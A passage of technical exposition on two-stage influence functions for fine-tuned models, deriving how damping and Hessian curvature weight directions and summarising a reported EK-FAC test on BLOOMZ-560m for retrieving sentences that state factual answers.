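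$$\Delta_{\text{ft}}=\alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\Delta_{\text{pt}},$$

where $H_{\text{ft}}$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. In a direction with fine-tuning curvature $\lambda$, a fraction $\alpha/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of the original shift survives. With $\alpha=0.0001$, that is one part in 100,000 for a curvature of 10, about 1 per cent for a curvature of 0.01, and the whole shift where the fine-tuning loss is exactly flat.

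Since $\Delta_{\text{pt}}$ is proportional to $H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}g$, the score is, up to a constant,

$$q^\top(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}g .$$

The formula divides by curvature twice. If both Hessians shared eigenvectors and had the spectrum from the original example, a flat direction would have nearly a million times the weight of a steep one, instead of a thousand times. Keeping only the steep directions would then discard even more of the influence than it does in single-stage estimates.

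Bao and colleagues tested this formula with EK-FAC on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned language model with 560 million parameters. The task was to find sentences that state the answer to a factual question. The two-stage score worked better than the single-stage score or the dot product with damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, but all three performed about equally well with damping of $10^{-4}$.

Damping barely affects steep directions, so the improvement must come mainly from flatter ones. The test measures retrieval of relevant sentences and involves no retraining. Even the best scores were far from perfect.
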